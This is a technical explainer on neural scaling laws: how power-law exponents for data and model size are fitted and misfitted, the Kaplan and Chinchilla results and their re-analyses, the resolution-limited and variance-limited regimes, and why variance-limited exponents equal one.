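# Scaling laws for generalisation in overparametrised neural networks: which exponents are universal and which depend on data and architecture

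## What is a neural scaling law, and how is its exponent measured?

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that relates a trained neural network's error to the resources used to train it. The error is the test loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions on examples not seen in training. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the usual penalty is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The resources are the number of training examples or tokens, D, the number of adjustable parameters, N, and the training compute, C, measured in arithmetic operations. For a language model that reads each token once, C is about 6ND. Theorists often use the width w, the number of units in a layer, instead of N.

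Over a wide range the loss follows a power law with an offset. For data it reads

L(D) = E + B · D^(−α_D)

where E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data there is, B is the coefficient and α_D is the exponent. The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss. The same form, with its own coefficient and exponent, serves for N, w and C.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource, where α is the exponent. That is 1,024 times as much for an exponent of 0.1, 8 times for 1/3, and twice for 1. A smaller coefficient reduces the data needed by the same factor at every target loss, while a larger exponent reduces it by a factor that grows as the target falls. It therefore matters whether the exponent is fixed or whether a better data set or architecture could raise it.

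### The record from 2017 to 2024

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on progressively larger subsets of their data. They found power laws in all four domains, with data exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas existing theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. For word-level language models the exponent was about 0.066, and it differed by no more than about one per cent between two quite different recurrent architectures. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper. In their sketch of the whole learning curve, error is flat while the network does little better than guess, then falls as a power law, and finally levels off at the irreducible error, though none of their real tasks reached that final stage.

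Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and read up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Where only model size limited performance they measured an exponent of 0.076, where only data did, 0.095, and for optimally spent compute, 0.050. They joined the first two in one formula:

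L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the joint fit gave α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. With unlimited data the formula reduces to (N_c/N)^α_N. It has no term for irreducible loss, so the predicted loss approaches zero as N and D grow. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not hold forever, since the entropy of language is not zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

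Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted what people now call the Chinchilla formula, after the 70-billion-parameter model that they built on the strength of it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

The first term represents the entropy of natural text. The second is the excess loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training for finitely many steps on a finite sample. The fit gave E = 1.69, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28.

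The exponents 0.076 and 0.34 are not directly comparable, because Kaplan's 0.076 applies to the whole loss and Hoffmann's 0.34 applies only to the part above E. With an exponent of 0.076, halving the quantity it describes takes a model about 9,000 times larger, compared with about 8 times larger for an exponent of 0.34.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-analysed Hoffmann's results and did not reproduce the data exponent. They recovered 245 of the original runs from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. After dropping five outliers, they refitted the same formula and obtained E = 1.82, α_N = 0.348 and α_D = 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.02 on both exponents. The model-size exponent hardly changed, but the data exponent rose from 0.28, so halving the data term takes less than 7 times as many tokens, rather than 12.

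Two ordinary mistakes explain the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over runs instead of summing it, and the smaller value made their optimiser stop too early. They also rounded 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also produced confidence intervals so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original advice on how to divide compute between model size and data has held up better than the exponents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed that advice.

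### How a measured exponent goes wrong

The most common mistake is to leave out the irreducible loss. Suppose a network has a loss of 4 after 1 million examples, 3 after 8 million, 2.5 after 64 million and 2.25 after 512 million. If the irreducible loss is 2, the reducible loss is 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. It halves with every eightfold increase in data, so the exponent is exactly 1/3. If the irreducible loss is left out, a straight line fitted by least squares to the logarithms of loss and data size gives an exponent of 0.092. The line passes within about 5 per cent of every point, which can look like a good fit on a logarithmic plot. But at 4,096 million examples it gives a loss of 1.78, which is below the irreducible loss, while the formula that includes the irreducible loss gives 2.125.

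If L = E + B · D^(−α), the local slope on a log-log plot has magnitude α · (L − E)/L, which is the true exponent times the fraction of the loss that is still reducible. The measured exponent therefore falls further below α as the loss approaches its floor, E. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) checked this in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* using six models from Pythia, a public family of language models. Leaving out the offset E cut the fitted exponent nearly in half and raised the squared error of the fit almost tenfold. They warn that the underestimate can easily exceed a factor of two in practice.

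The same rule explains part of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents. With the refitted Chinchilla values and unlimited data, the apparent exponent is 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, and Kaplan's 0.076 lies between the two. The comparison is rough because the texts and tokenisers differ. It also doesn't explain why Kaplan's line showed no visible bend, since the apparent exponent would be 0.24 at a million parameters.

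Different ways of counting parameters probably explain some of the remaining difference. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which stores a vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, because the trend was cleaner without it. Hoffmann and colleagues counted it. In a model with 2 layers of width 128, the table holds 6.4 million parameters and the rest of the network holds 0.4 million. In a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the table holds about 5 per cent of the total. Going from the first model to the second multiplies N by 3,750 without embeddings but only by 228 with them. If the loss falls between the two models as Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies, the exponent on the total count is about 0.115. Leaving the table out stretches the N axis most among small models, which flattens the curve where the offset would make it steep.

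Whether embedding parameters are counted also affects how the best model size N grows with compute C. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and found that with embeddings included, the best N and the best dataset size D grow at nearly the same rate, as in Chinchilla. With embeddings excluded, the best N grew as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's C^0.73.

Untuned training settings are harder to detect. In principle L(N, D) is the lowest loss that any choice of learning rate, batch size and so on can reach at that N and D, but in practice researchers search a small grid of settings. If the search is worse at one end of the range than at the other, the slope of the fitted line changes. Hoffmann and colleagues criticised Kaplan's runs on these grounds, because they all used the same learning-rate schedule regardless of their length. A model stopped early in a long schedule has a higher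 loss than it would on a schedule that matched the length of its run. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan–Chinchilla discrepancy without changing the schedule, though they allow that the schedule may matter more in deeper models. They also suggest that the power law in N might disappear if training found the best parameters at every size, since small models often fall short because training fails to find good parameters that do exist.

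The exponent also depends on how error is measured. For one set of image classifiers, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.31 when only the top guess counted and 0.49 when any of five guesses could be correct.

The measured exponent also depends on the range of the data. A power law with an offset has three free parameters, and over a short range a higher floor with a steeper fall looks much like a lower floor with a gentler one. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in the frontier of loss against compute, so extrapolating from small models gives a different result from extrapolating from large ones. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately at each model size, they got data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, apart from some outliers, and the values changed with the window of points they used.

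Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this trade-off. They took four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's, fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, and searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set. Among the equally good fits, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread reflects poor optimisation, since the standard fits were between 2 and 180 per cent worse than the best possible. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed 75-fold. A good fit within the range of the data is therefore weak evidence about the exponent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports the same pattern in Hoffmann's runs, where the Chinchilla formula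 fits the full set well but its forecasts from smaller runs get worse the further they extrapolate in compute.

Even with plenty of runs, the exponent depends on the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of the two Chinchilla terms to a further power k, so that model size and data interact as they do in Kaplan's formula:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

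The loss in this formula falls with exponent αk when data is unlimited and with exponent βk when parameters are unlimited. On Farseer, a public grid of about 400 training runs, the formula halved the error on held-out runs inside the grid, and the fitted exponents were lower by a third or more.

| Fit | Runs | α_N | α_D | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, joint formula | web text | 0.076 | 0.103 | none in the formula |
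| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla, 240 runs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| Videau and colleagues, Chinchilla formula | Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Videau and colleagues, with the extra power k | Farseer | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

(The last row gives αk and βk, the exponents of the loss itself.) Videau and colleagues point out that none of the runs comes near saturation, so the data determine the total loss but not how it divides between a constant and a slowly falling term. They therefore do not conclude that the floor has vanished. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was much closer to 1, so this ambiguity affects the refitted exponents there less. The exponent also depends on which runs are fitted. On Videau and colleagues' own grid, the plain Chinchilla formula gave α_N = 0.34 for all the runs and 0.52 for the low-compute runs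 along the edges.

### Kernels, infinite width and two kinds of training

Measurements this imprecise cannot settle by themselves which exponents are universal. The alternative is to derive the exponents, and most derivations concern overparametrised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the training set exactly. Most large language models don't meet this definition. Chinchilla, for example, was trained on twenty tokens per parameter. Some of Kaplan's data-limited runs do meet it, with a model of about 700 million parameters trained on as few as 22 million tokens.

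As a model grows, its test error first falls, then climbs to a peak at the size where the model can just fit every training point, then falls again (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). Classical statistics would predict that models past the peak fail on new data. Infinitely many parameter settings fit the training data there, so the test error depends on which one training finds. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights. This solution fits the data as far as possible with features that vary strongly across the inputs, because those need only small weights.

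The same analysis extends to neural networks through kernels. A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights chosen to fit the training targets. This amounts to linear regression in a fixed set of features, where K(x, x′) is the inner product of the two inputs' feature vectors. The kernel's eigenvalues measure how strongly each independent pattern in those features varies across the data. The smaller a pattern's eigenvalue, the more examples the method needs to learn it.

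A very wide network can turn into a kernel method. Under the standard scaling of the initial weights, the wider the layers, the less any single parameter has to move for the output to change by a given amount. In the limit of infinite width the parameters θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that a first-order expansion becomes exact:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇f(x; θ₀), is a fixed list of features for the input x. The inner products of these lists form the neural tangent kernel, and gradient descent on the network becomes regression with that kernel. Researchers call this the lazy regime because the network's internal features hardly change during training. The learning curve then depends only on the kernel's eigenvalues and on how the target divides among its eigenvectors, so one can calculate the exponents.

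In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the internal features adapt to the task. The kernel shifts towards the target during training, and the network can need far fewer examples than in the lazy regime, especially when its initial kernel suited the task badly. The regime depends on the scale of the initial weights and the learning rate as well as on width, and an infinitely wide network can be in either regime. Lavie and colleagues note that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Applying an exponent from kernel theory to them therefore requires a separate argument.

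### What it means to call an exponent universal

An exponent is universal if it keeps its value across a wide class of data sets and architectures, while the coefficient can vary. A claim of universality always needs to specify that class, because an exponent can be nearly universal across architectures but vary widely with the data. Hestness and colleagues, for example, measured exponents that barely changed between architectures within a domain but differed about fivefold between word-level language modelling and image classification.

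Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, and that data and architecture mainly affect the coefficients. They predict a data exponent of 1/3 and count both 0.28 and 0.37 as close to it. The refitted value is within two standard errors of 1/3. But those standard errors are calculated assuming that the Chinchilla formula is correct, and changing the formula fitted to the Farseer runs moved the data exponent from 0.24 to 0.16. Agreement with 1/3 is therefore weak evidence for their claim. A stronger test would vary the data or the architecture, retune the training settings at each size, fit the irreducible loss as a free parameter, and check whether the exponent changes.

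## Which regimes are there, and how can one tell them apart?

Whether an exponent is universal depends largely on which resource is scarce, training data or model size. Adding more of the scarce resource keeps lowering the loss, whereas adding more of the ample one soon stops helping. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) classifies regimes on this basis, and most later theory uses its terms.

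In resolution-limited scaling, the loss falls as whichever of the number of examples or parameters is the bottleneck increases. The increase lets the model capture finer detail in the target, and how much this helps depends on the data. The exponent usually lies between 0 and 1, and one explanation relates it to the number of dimensions in which the data vary.

In variance-limited scaling, the loss approaches a finite limit as the more plentiful resource grows. For example, if a network trains on only 100 images, its loss approaches a limit set by those images as the network gets wider. The gap at finite width w comes from random fluctuations around the infinitely wide network, and their variance shrinks as 1/w. The exponent is 1 whenever the limit exists and the loss varies smoothly around it, so it should be the same for almost any data and architecture.

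Two resources and two kinds of scaling give four cases. In the table, L(D, ∞) is the loss with D examples and an unlimited model, and L(∞, N) is the loss with N parameters and unlimited data.

| Scarce resource | Resource increased | Kind of scaling | Quantity plotted | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data | Resolution-limited | The loss itself, above any irreducible loss | α_D, depends on the data |
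| Data | Model size | Variance-limited | Distance from L(D, ∞) | 1 in width; 1/2 in N for a deep network, 1 in N for a linear model |
| Model size | Model size | Resolution-limited | The loss itself, above any irreducible loss | α_N, depends on the data |
| Model size | Data | Variance-limited | Distance from L(∞, N) | 1 in D |

The second row has two exponents for N because parameter count grows differently with width in deep networks and linear models. In a deep network of fixed depth, most parameters are weights between neighbouring layers, so N grows as w². Halving the distance from the limit requires doubling the width, which quadruples the number of parameters. A linear model has one parameter per feature, so halving the distance requires only twice as many parameters.

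Bahri and colleagues tested all four cases. To test variance-limited scaling in data, they trained networks of about a thousand parameters on much larger sets of images. To test variance-limited scaling in width, they trained networks between 64 and 11,585 units wide on 100 examples. In both cases, the exponents were close to 1 across several image data sets, two types of network and two loss functions. They used larger residual networks for the resolution-limited cases, and there the exponent varied between data sets. They found the same contrast in linear models with random features, trained on images of handwritten digits. Shrinking the images changed the resolution-limited exponents but left the variance-limited ones at 1.

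### One model, two exponents

A toy loss shows how both exponents can come from a single model:

L(D, w) = D^(−0.5) · (1 + D/w), for D well below w

At a fixed width of 10 million, the loss is 0.100 with 100 examples and 0.0100 with 10,000. A hundredfold increase in data divides the loss by ten, so the exponent is 0.5.

If the data is fixed at 10,000 examples and the width increases from 100,000 to 1 million and then to 10 million, the loss falls from 0.0110 to 0.0101 and then to 0.01001. The limit at infinite width is 0.01, so the distances from it are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. They fall tenfold with each tenfold increase in width, which gives an exponent of 1. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the losses without first subtracting the limit gives an exponent of about 0.02, which misleadingly suggests that width hardly matters.

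The toy loss approximates a formula for random-feature models, which are linear models trained on w randomly drawn, fixed features. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, consider the case where the kernel's k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−b) and the target's power along the eigenvectors falls at the same rate. Without label noise or a penalty on large weights, the loss is proportional to

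D^(−(b−1)) / (1 − D/w) when D < w

w^(−(b−1)) / (1 − w/D) when w < D

With b = 1.5, the first line reduces to the toy loss when D is much smaller than w. The second line is the first with D and w swapped, so the exponent is now 0.5 for width and 1 for data. Both lines diverge at D = w, the peak where the model can just fit every training point.

### A correction to the taxonomy

Bahri and colleagues call their four cases "scaling regimes", but Atanasov and colleagues object that resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling are "not different scaling regimes". A model with more features than examples shows both at once, with resolution-limited scaling when one adds data and variance-limited scaling when one adds features. Atanasov and colleagues use "regime" for the different ways the bottleneck's exponent can arise. In their models, the target, the penalty on large weights, label noise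 or the randomness of the features may dominate the error, and each gives a different exponent.

After this correction, the table is still valid as a classification of slopes. There are two situations, scarce data and scarce model size, and each has two slopes. The bottleneck's exponent still depends on the data, while the ample resource's exponent is still usually 1. But calling a model variance-limited is ambiguous without naming the resource.

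Atanasov and colleagues also show that width can affect the data curve long before width becomes the bottleneck. If the target is smooth enough relative to the kernel, the error due to limited data falls so fast that the fluctuations due to finite width soon exceed it, and the data curve bends to a smaller exponent. With b = 1.5 and a very smooth target, by their formulas this bend comes at about w^0.4 examples, up to a constant factor. For a width of 100,000, that is around 100 examples, where the exponent drops from 3 to 0.5. So a large ratio of width to data doesn't guarantee that the measured exponent is that of an infinitely wide model.

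### How to diagnose the bottleneck

The basic test is to vary one resource at a time. The experimenter holds the data fixed and widens the network at constant depth, retuning the learning rate at each width and averaging over several random initialisations. If the loss never levels off, model size is the bottleneck over the range tested. If it levels off, the experimenter adds data and repeats the test. If the plateau drops, data were the bottleneck. An unchanged plateau points to something else, such as the irreducible loss, too little training or poor tuning.

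The next step is to plot the distance from the plateau, where a small error in the estimated plateau can change the exponent considerably. In the toy example the true limit is 0.01. An estimate of 0.00999, which is 0.1% too low, gives an exponent of 0.74 instead of 1 between the two largest widths. Widening the network further makes this worse, because the distance shrinks while the error in the plateau stays the same.

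To avoid fitting the plateau, Bahri and colleagues also trained a linearised version of the network from each random initialisation. The linearised network's loss approximates the infinite-width limit, so they subtracted it from the real network's loss and averaged the difference over 50 initialisations. The method relies on small learning rates and no weight penalty, which keep an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime. Nobody can compute the infinite-width loss of a large language model this way, so researchers have to estimate it from the same runs they use to fit the exponent.

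Another check is whether losses from many combinations of D and N fall on one curve when rescaled, as they should if a theory has the right exponents. For example, multiplying the toy loss by D^0.5 leaves 1 + D/w, which depends only on the ratio of data to width. A run with 100 examples and width 10,000 and a run with 10,000 examples and width 1 million both give 1.01. Runs limited by data lie on the flat part of the curve, and runs limited by model size lie on the sloping part. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) reports such a collapse onto one curve for a model in which the two resolution-limited exponents differ. A collapse is harder to produce by accident than a single straight line, because the same exponents have to work on both sides of the crossover.

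Fitting one of the standard formulas to the runs cannot replace these tests, because each formula fixes in advance how the loss approaches its limit. In the Chinchilla formula, the distance from L(D, ∞) is A/N^α_N at every D, so the exponent in N is the same whether model size is scarce or ample. Kaplan's formula does separate the two cases. With N fixed and D large, the distance from the limit falls as 1/D, and Bahri and colleagues note that variance-limited scaling helped to motivate this choice. With D fixed and N large, the exponent is α_N/α_D, which is 0.74 in Kaplan's joint fit, whereas the predicted exponent for a deep network is 0.5.

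### The MIST chemistry models

A recent set of chemistry models shows how easy it is to mislabel a regime. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes MIST, a family of transformers trained to fill in missing pieces of molecules written as text. The paper fits the Chinchilla formula to 138 models with 393,000 to 603 million parameters, adding factors to account for badly chosen learning rates and layer shapes. The fitted exponent is 0.93 for parameter count (95 per cent credible interval 0.77 to 1.09) and 0.54 for data (0.46 to 0.63).

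Wadell and colleagues take the first exponent to be about 1 and conclude that MIST is variance-limited in model size. They interpret the second as resolution-limited scaling in data and infer that data are the main bottleneck. The two interpretations are consistent, since the taxonomy predicts both slopes when data are scarce.

However, the taxonomy predicts an exponent of 1 in width, which for a deep network of fixed depth means 1/2 in parameter count. The interval excludes 1/2, as do the intervals in all five versions of the fit that Wadell and colleagues report, the lowest of which starts at 0.62. At fixed depth, an exponent of 0.93 in parameters would be 1.86 in width, and it would be higher still if depth grew with width. An exponent of 1 in parameter count would be consistent with a linear random-feature model, but MIST's pretraining adjusts all the layers of a transformer.

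The exponent near 1 is also uncertain. The version of the fit with the smallest prediction error gives exponents of 0.85 in parameters and 0.52 in data, and even its predictions differ from the measured losses by 20 per cent on average. Without the extra factors, the exponents are 0.84 and 0.75, and the estimated irreducible loss is 0.030 instead of about 0.002.

The sizes of the trained models also do not suggest that parameters were plentiful. The largest has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained to predict 17 billion masked tokens, about nine per parameter. In the width experiment of Bahri and colleagues, by contrast, the width alone was up to a hundred times the number of examples. This comparison is not conclusive, because tokens within a molecule are not independent examples, but it does not support the variance-limited interpretation.

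In the conference talk *Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, Bahri describes the classification as based on the mechanism behind the scaling, so an exponent close to 1 is only a clue. The MIST value could equally be a resolution-limited exponent that happens to be large. The kernel theory of Bahri and colleagues would count against this reading, because it makes the resolution-limited exponents for data and model size equal, but the theory in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* allows them to differ. The additive formula cannot distinguish the two readings. To test them, one would have to train progressively wider MIST models of fixed depth on one data set, check whether the distance from the plateau falls as 1/w, and then see whether more data lowers the plateau.

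If the exponent in parameters is larger than the one in data, the best use of a growing compute budget is to increase the data faster than the model. This advice from the MIST fits depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, not on which regime the fits are assigned to. Wadell and colleagues estimate the ratio at 1.75 in their main fit and at 1.14 without the extra factors that correct for imperfect tuning. The interval around 1.14 includes 1, so the advice depends on how they made that correction.

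### Which kind of scaling matters for large language models

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, argue that variance-limited scaling has "limited relevance" for forecasting language models' capabilities. Variance-limited scaling describes what happens when one resource grows and the other is capped, whereas developers have kept increasing both. They point to measured exponents of roughly 1/10 to 1/20, far below the 1 that classical learning theory gives for a model of fixed size. Bahri and colleagues likewise consider resolution-limited scaling closer to how people train real networks.

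The toy loss supports this argument. If width stays at ten times the number of examples, the loss is 1.1 · D^(−0.5). The variance-limited term only multiplies the coefficient by 1.1, and the exponent is the resolution-limited one. The overall trend therefore need not have a universal exponent, even if the exponent for the ample resource is universally 1.

Anwar and colleagues add that neither kind of scaling describes the case they consider most important for forecasting, in which developers increase data and model size together to minimise loss for a given amount of compute. Neither resource is then effectively unlimited, and training time also matters.

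*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) concentrates on variance-limited scaling because it allows targeted studies of networks in applied settings. Anwar and colleagues also accept that this kind of scaling could become relevant if training data ran short while models kept growing. The gains would be small, since in the toy example with 10,000 examples, increasing the width from 1 million to infinity lowers the loss by only 1 per cent.

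## Why can the exponent be one whatever the data and the architecture?

The exponent of 1 comes from averaging. An average of n independent random quantities typically differs from its expected value by order 1/√n. If the loss is a smooth function of that average, the first-order effects of deviations in opposite directions cancel, leaving a term proportional to the squared deviation, which is of order 1/n. The average is over training examples when the dataset grows and over a layer's units when the width grows. The data and the architecture affect only the coefficient, by determining how much the examples or units vary and how sharply the loss curves.

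### Learning a probability table by counting

The simplest learner that follows this law is a table of counts. Suppose a source produces one of V outcomes, independently each time, and outcome a has probability p_a. After D observations, the learner estimates p_a by q_a, the share of observations in which a occurred. This estimate is right on average, and its variance is p_a(1 − p_a)/D. The cross-entropy loss is −Σ p_a log q_a. Expanding the logarithm around p_a and averaging over data sets gives

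mean loss = H + Σ (1 − p_a)/(2D) + smaller terms = H + (V − 1)/(2D) + smaller terms

where H is the entropy of the source, which is the irreducible loss. The term linear in q_a − p_a vanishes. Barkeshli and colleagues derive this formula as a baseline for their transformers. It assumes some small correction that keeps the estimates above zero, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

With 1,001 outcomes, the excess loss is about 0.005 after 100,000 observations and 0.0005 after a million. The leading term is the same whether or not the outcomes are equally likely, but the smaller terms depend on the probabilities and are large when some outcomes are rare. The excess loss therefore follows the law only once every outcome has occurred many times.

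The table has V − 1 free parameters, because the probabilities must sum to 1. More generally, a well-behaved statistical model with k parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, has an expected excess loss of about k/(2D) if it can represent the true distribution. If it can't, the coefficient changes but the exponent is still one. Statisticians call this 1/D decay the parametric rate.

The exponent does depend on the loss. Squared error also gives 1/D for the table, but Hestness and colleagues used absolute error and obtained 1/√D. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

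Counting also works for a random walk on a graph, where the next node depends only on the current one. Each node needs its own table, and the total excess loss is about (2 × edges − nodes)/(2D). Barkeshli and colleagues used a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges, for which the excess loss is about 49,000/D.

Their two-layer transformers mostly had data exponents below one. The exponent averaged 0.75 on walks over this graph and 0.55 on sequences generated from the frequencies of token pairs in web text, though one larger graph gave 1.36. These results don't contradict the law, which assumes that the training procedure stays the same as the data grow. The transformers read each token only once, so more data also meant more training steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that letting the transformers reread tokens might raise the exponent.

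### The derivation for data

Bahri and colleagues follow the training run rather than expand around a single best setting of the weights, because many settings can fit the same data equally well. They fix the architecture, initial weights, learning rate and number of steps, and consider gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step.

For any given weights, the training loss is an average over D examples, so it fluctuates around the population loss (the average over all possible examples) with a variance of order 1/D. Its gradient fluctuates around the gradient of the population loss with a variance of the same order. Each gradient step therefore contains an error of typical size 1/√D that averages to zero over random draws of the training set.

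If the final weights depend smoothly on these errors, one can write them as

θ_D = θ_∞ + u + v

where θ_∞ are the weights that the same run would reach with unlimited data. The shift u is proportional to the gradient errors, so it has size 1/√D and averages to zero. The shift v is proportional to their squares, so it has size 1/D and generally does not average to zero.

Expanding the test loss around θ_∞ and averaging over training sets gives

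mean L(θ_D) = L(θ_∞) + ∇L · mean(v) + ½ mean(uᵀHu) + smaller terms

where ∇L and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at θ_∞. The term ∇L · u has averaged out, and both remaining corrections are of order 1/D. If training ends at a minimum of the population loss, ∇L is zero and only the curvature term remains. But the argument doesn't require a minimum, so it also covers runs that stop early.

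If a single run stops away from a minimum, ∇L · u does not average out, and at large D it exceeds the terms of interest. An experiment therefore has to average over many training sets. Bahri and colleagues expect the result to hold on average for training in small random batches if the batch size and other settings stay fixed as D grows, but they don't prove it.

### The derivation for width

For width, the training set stays fixed and the randomness comes from the initial weights. The clearest case is a random-feature model, whose kernel is an average over w features:

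K(x, x′) = (1/w) Σ φ_i(x) φ_i(x′)

where φ_i(x) is the value of the i-th feature for the input x. Since the features are independent random draws, the kernel fluctuates around its infinite-width limit with a variance of order 1/w. The predictions are a smooth function of the kernel as long as the regression problem is well conditioned, so their variance is also of order 1/w. In a deep network the units of later layers are not independent of one another, but the calculations that Bahri and colleagues draw on give the same order for the trained network's fluctuations around a linear model.

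Let the prediction for some input be f_w = f_∞ + δ, where δ has mean m/w and variance s/w over initialisations. For squared error with target y,

mean (f_w − y)² = (f_∞ − y)² + [2(f_∞ − y)m + s]/w + smaller terms

The part of δ that has size 1/√w contributes nothing to first order because it averages to zero. Its square contributes s/w. Other smooth losses give the same power of w, with their own slope and curvature in the bracket. (The inverse-width law that some researchers derive from superposition has a different origin.)

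Both derivations require that a limit exists, that the loss and the result of training vary smoothly around it, and that the other resource stays fixed. The last condition matters because the coefficient usually depends on the other resource. In the toy loss D^(−0.5) · (1 + D/w), for example, the gap due to finite width is D^0.5/w. If the data grow in proportion to the width, that gap falls only as w^(−0.5). One of these conditions fails for some models and data, but none of the conditions refers to a particular data set or architecture.

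They also do not require the infinitely wide network to be in the lazy regime. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that the variance of the output falls with width in the same way in the lazy and feature-learning regimes. In the lazy regime, the variance comes from fluctuations of the initial neural tangent kernel. In the feature-learning regime, it probably follows from the central limit theorem, since the output is an average over many units.

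### What the experiments found

To test the data law, Bahri and colleagues needed networks so small that an ordinary image collection would count as unlimited data. The fully connected networks had three layers of eight units, and the convolutional networks had eight channels. The team shrank the images for the fully connected networks to limit the number of input weights, and averaged each point over 20 random training sets. In the width test, the team trained networks with two hidden layers for 100 to 500 steps. The exponent stayed close to 1 at these different stages of training, as the derivation predicts.

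The width law is hard to measure because, under the standard initialisation, the test loss varies from one network to the next even at infinite width. Each network starts with a different random output, and training corrects that output only as far as the training examples constrain it. If the variation in loss stays constant while the gap to the infinite-width loss falls as 1/w, each doubling of the width w quadruples the number of networks needed to resolve the gap.

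Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 150 networks with hidden layers 30 units wide at each data size on handwritten digits, small photographs and simulated particle-detector readings. As the data grew, the standard deviation of the test loss over initialisations fell roughly in proportion to the mean, so the ratio of the two levelled off. The paper's calculations for infinitely wide networks gave the same result at large data sizes. Estimating the mean test loss to a given relative precision therefore takes about as many networks with a large training set as with a small one.

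Bahri and colleagues avoided the scatter by subtracting the loss of a linearised network with the same initial weights. But that network is also finite, so its loss differs from the infinite-width limit by an amount of order 1/w. The subtraction largely cancels the effect of the random initial features and leaves the part of the gap that comes from nonlinear training. The measured exponent of 1 is good evidence for how that part scales, but not for how the whole gap does.

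Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, studied the whole gap. For fully connected networks of fixed depth they predicted

ε(N) − ε(∞) = C₀ N^(−1/2) + C₁ N^(−3/4) + terms of order 1/N

where ε is the test error and C₀ and C₁ are constants. In terms of width, the leading term falls as 1/w. Their measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, agreed with this. The formula only applies above a threshold size N*, below which the network can no longer fit the training set.

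Random-feature models allow a more exact check, because one can calculate the correction as well as its exponent. Kim (2026) did this in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* for ridge regression on 32 one-dimensional training points, using features from random networks 256 to 2,048 units wide. Physicists call the leading effect of the kernel's fluctuations around its mean a "loop correction". On a log-log plot against width, the calculated correction had a slope of −1.012 for the training error and −1.017 for both the test error and the difference between the two errors.

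Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kim's formula already contains an explicit factor of 1/w. As Kim acknowledges, the slopes mainly show that the rest of the formula hardly changes with width. A less circular test compared the actual error, averaged over 6,000 draws of the features, with the error predicted from the mean kernel alone. The difference fell as width increased, with slopes between −1.013 and −1.018 at three strengths of the ridge. Subtracting the calculated correction shrank this difference at least tenfold in all 126 comparisons, which covered six combinations of target and architecture, seven widths and three measures of error. The approximation became less accurate with a much weaker ridge.

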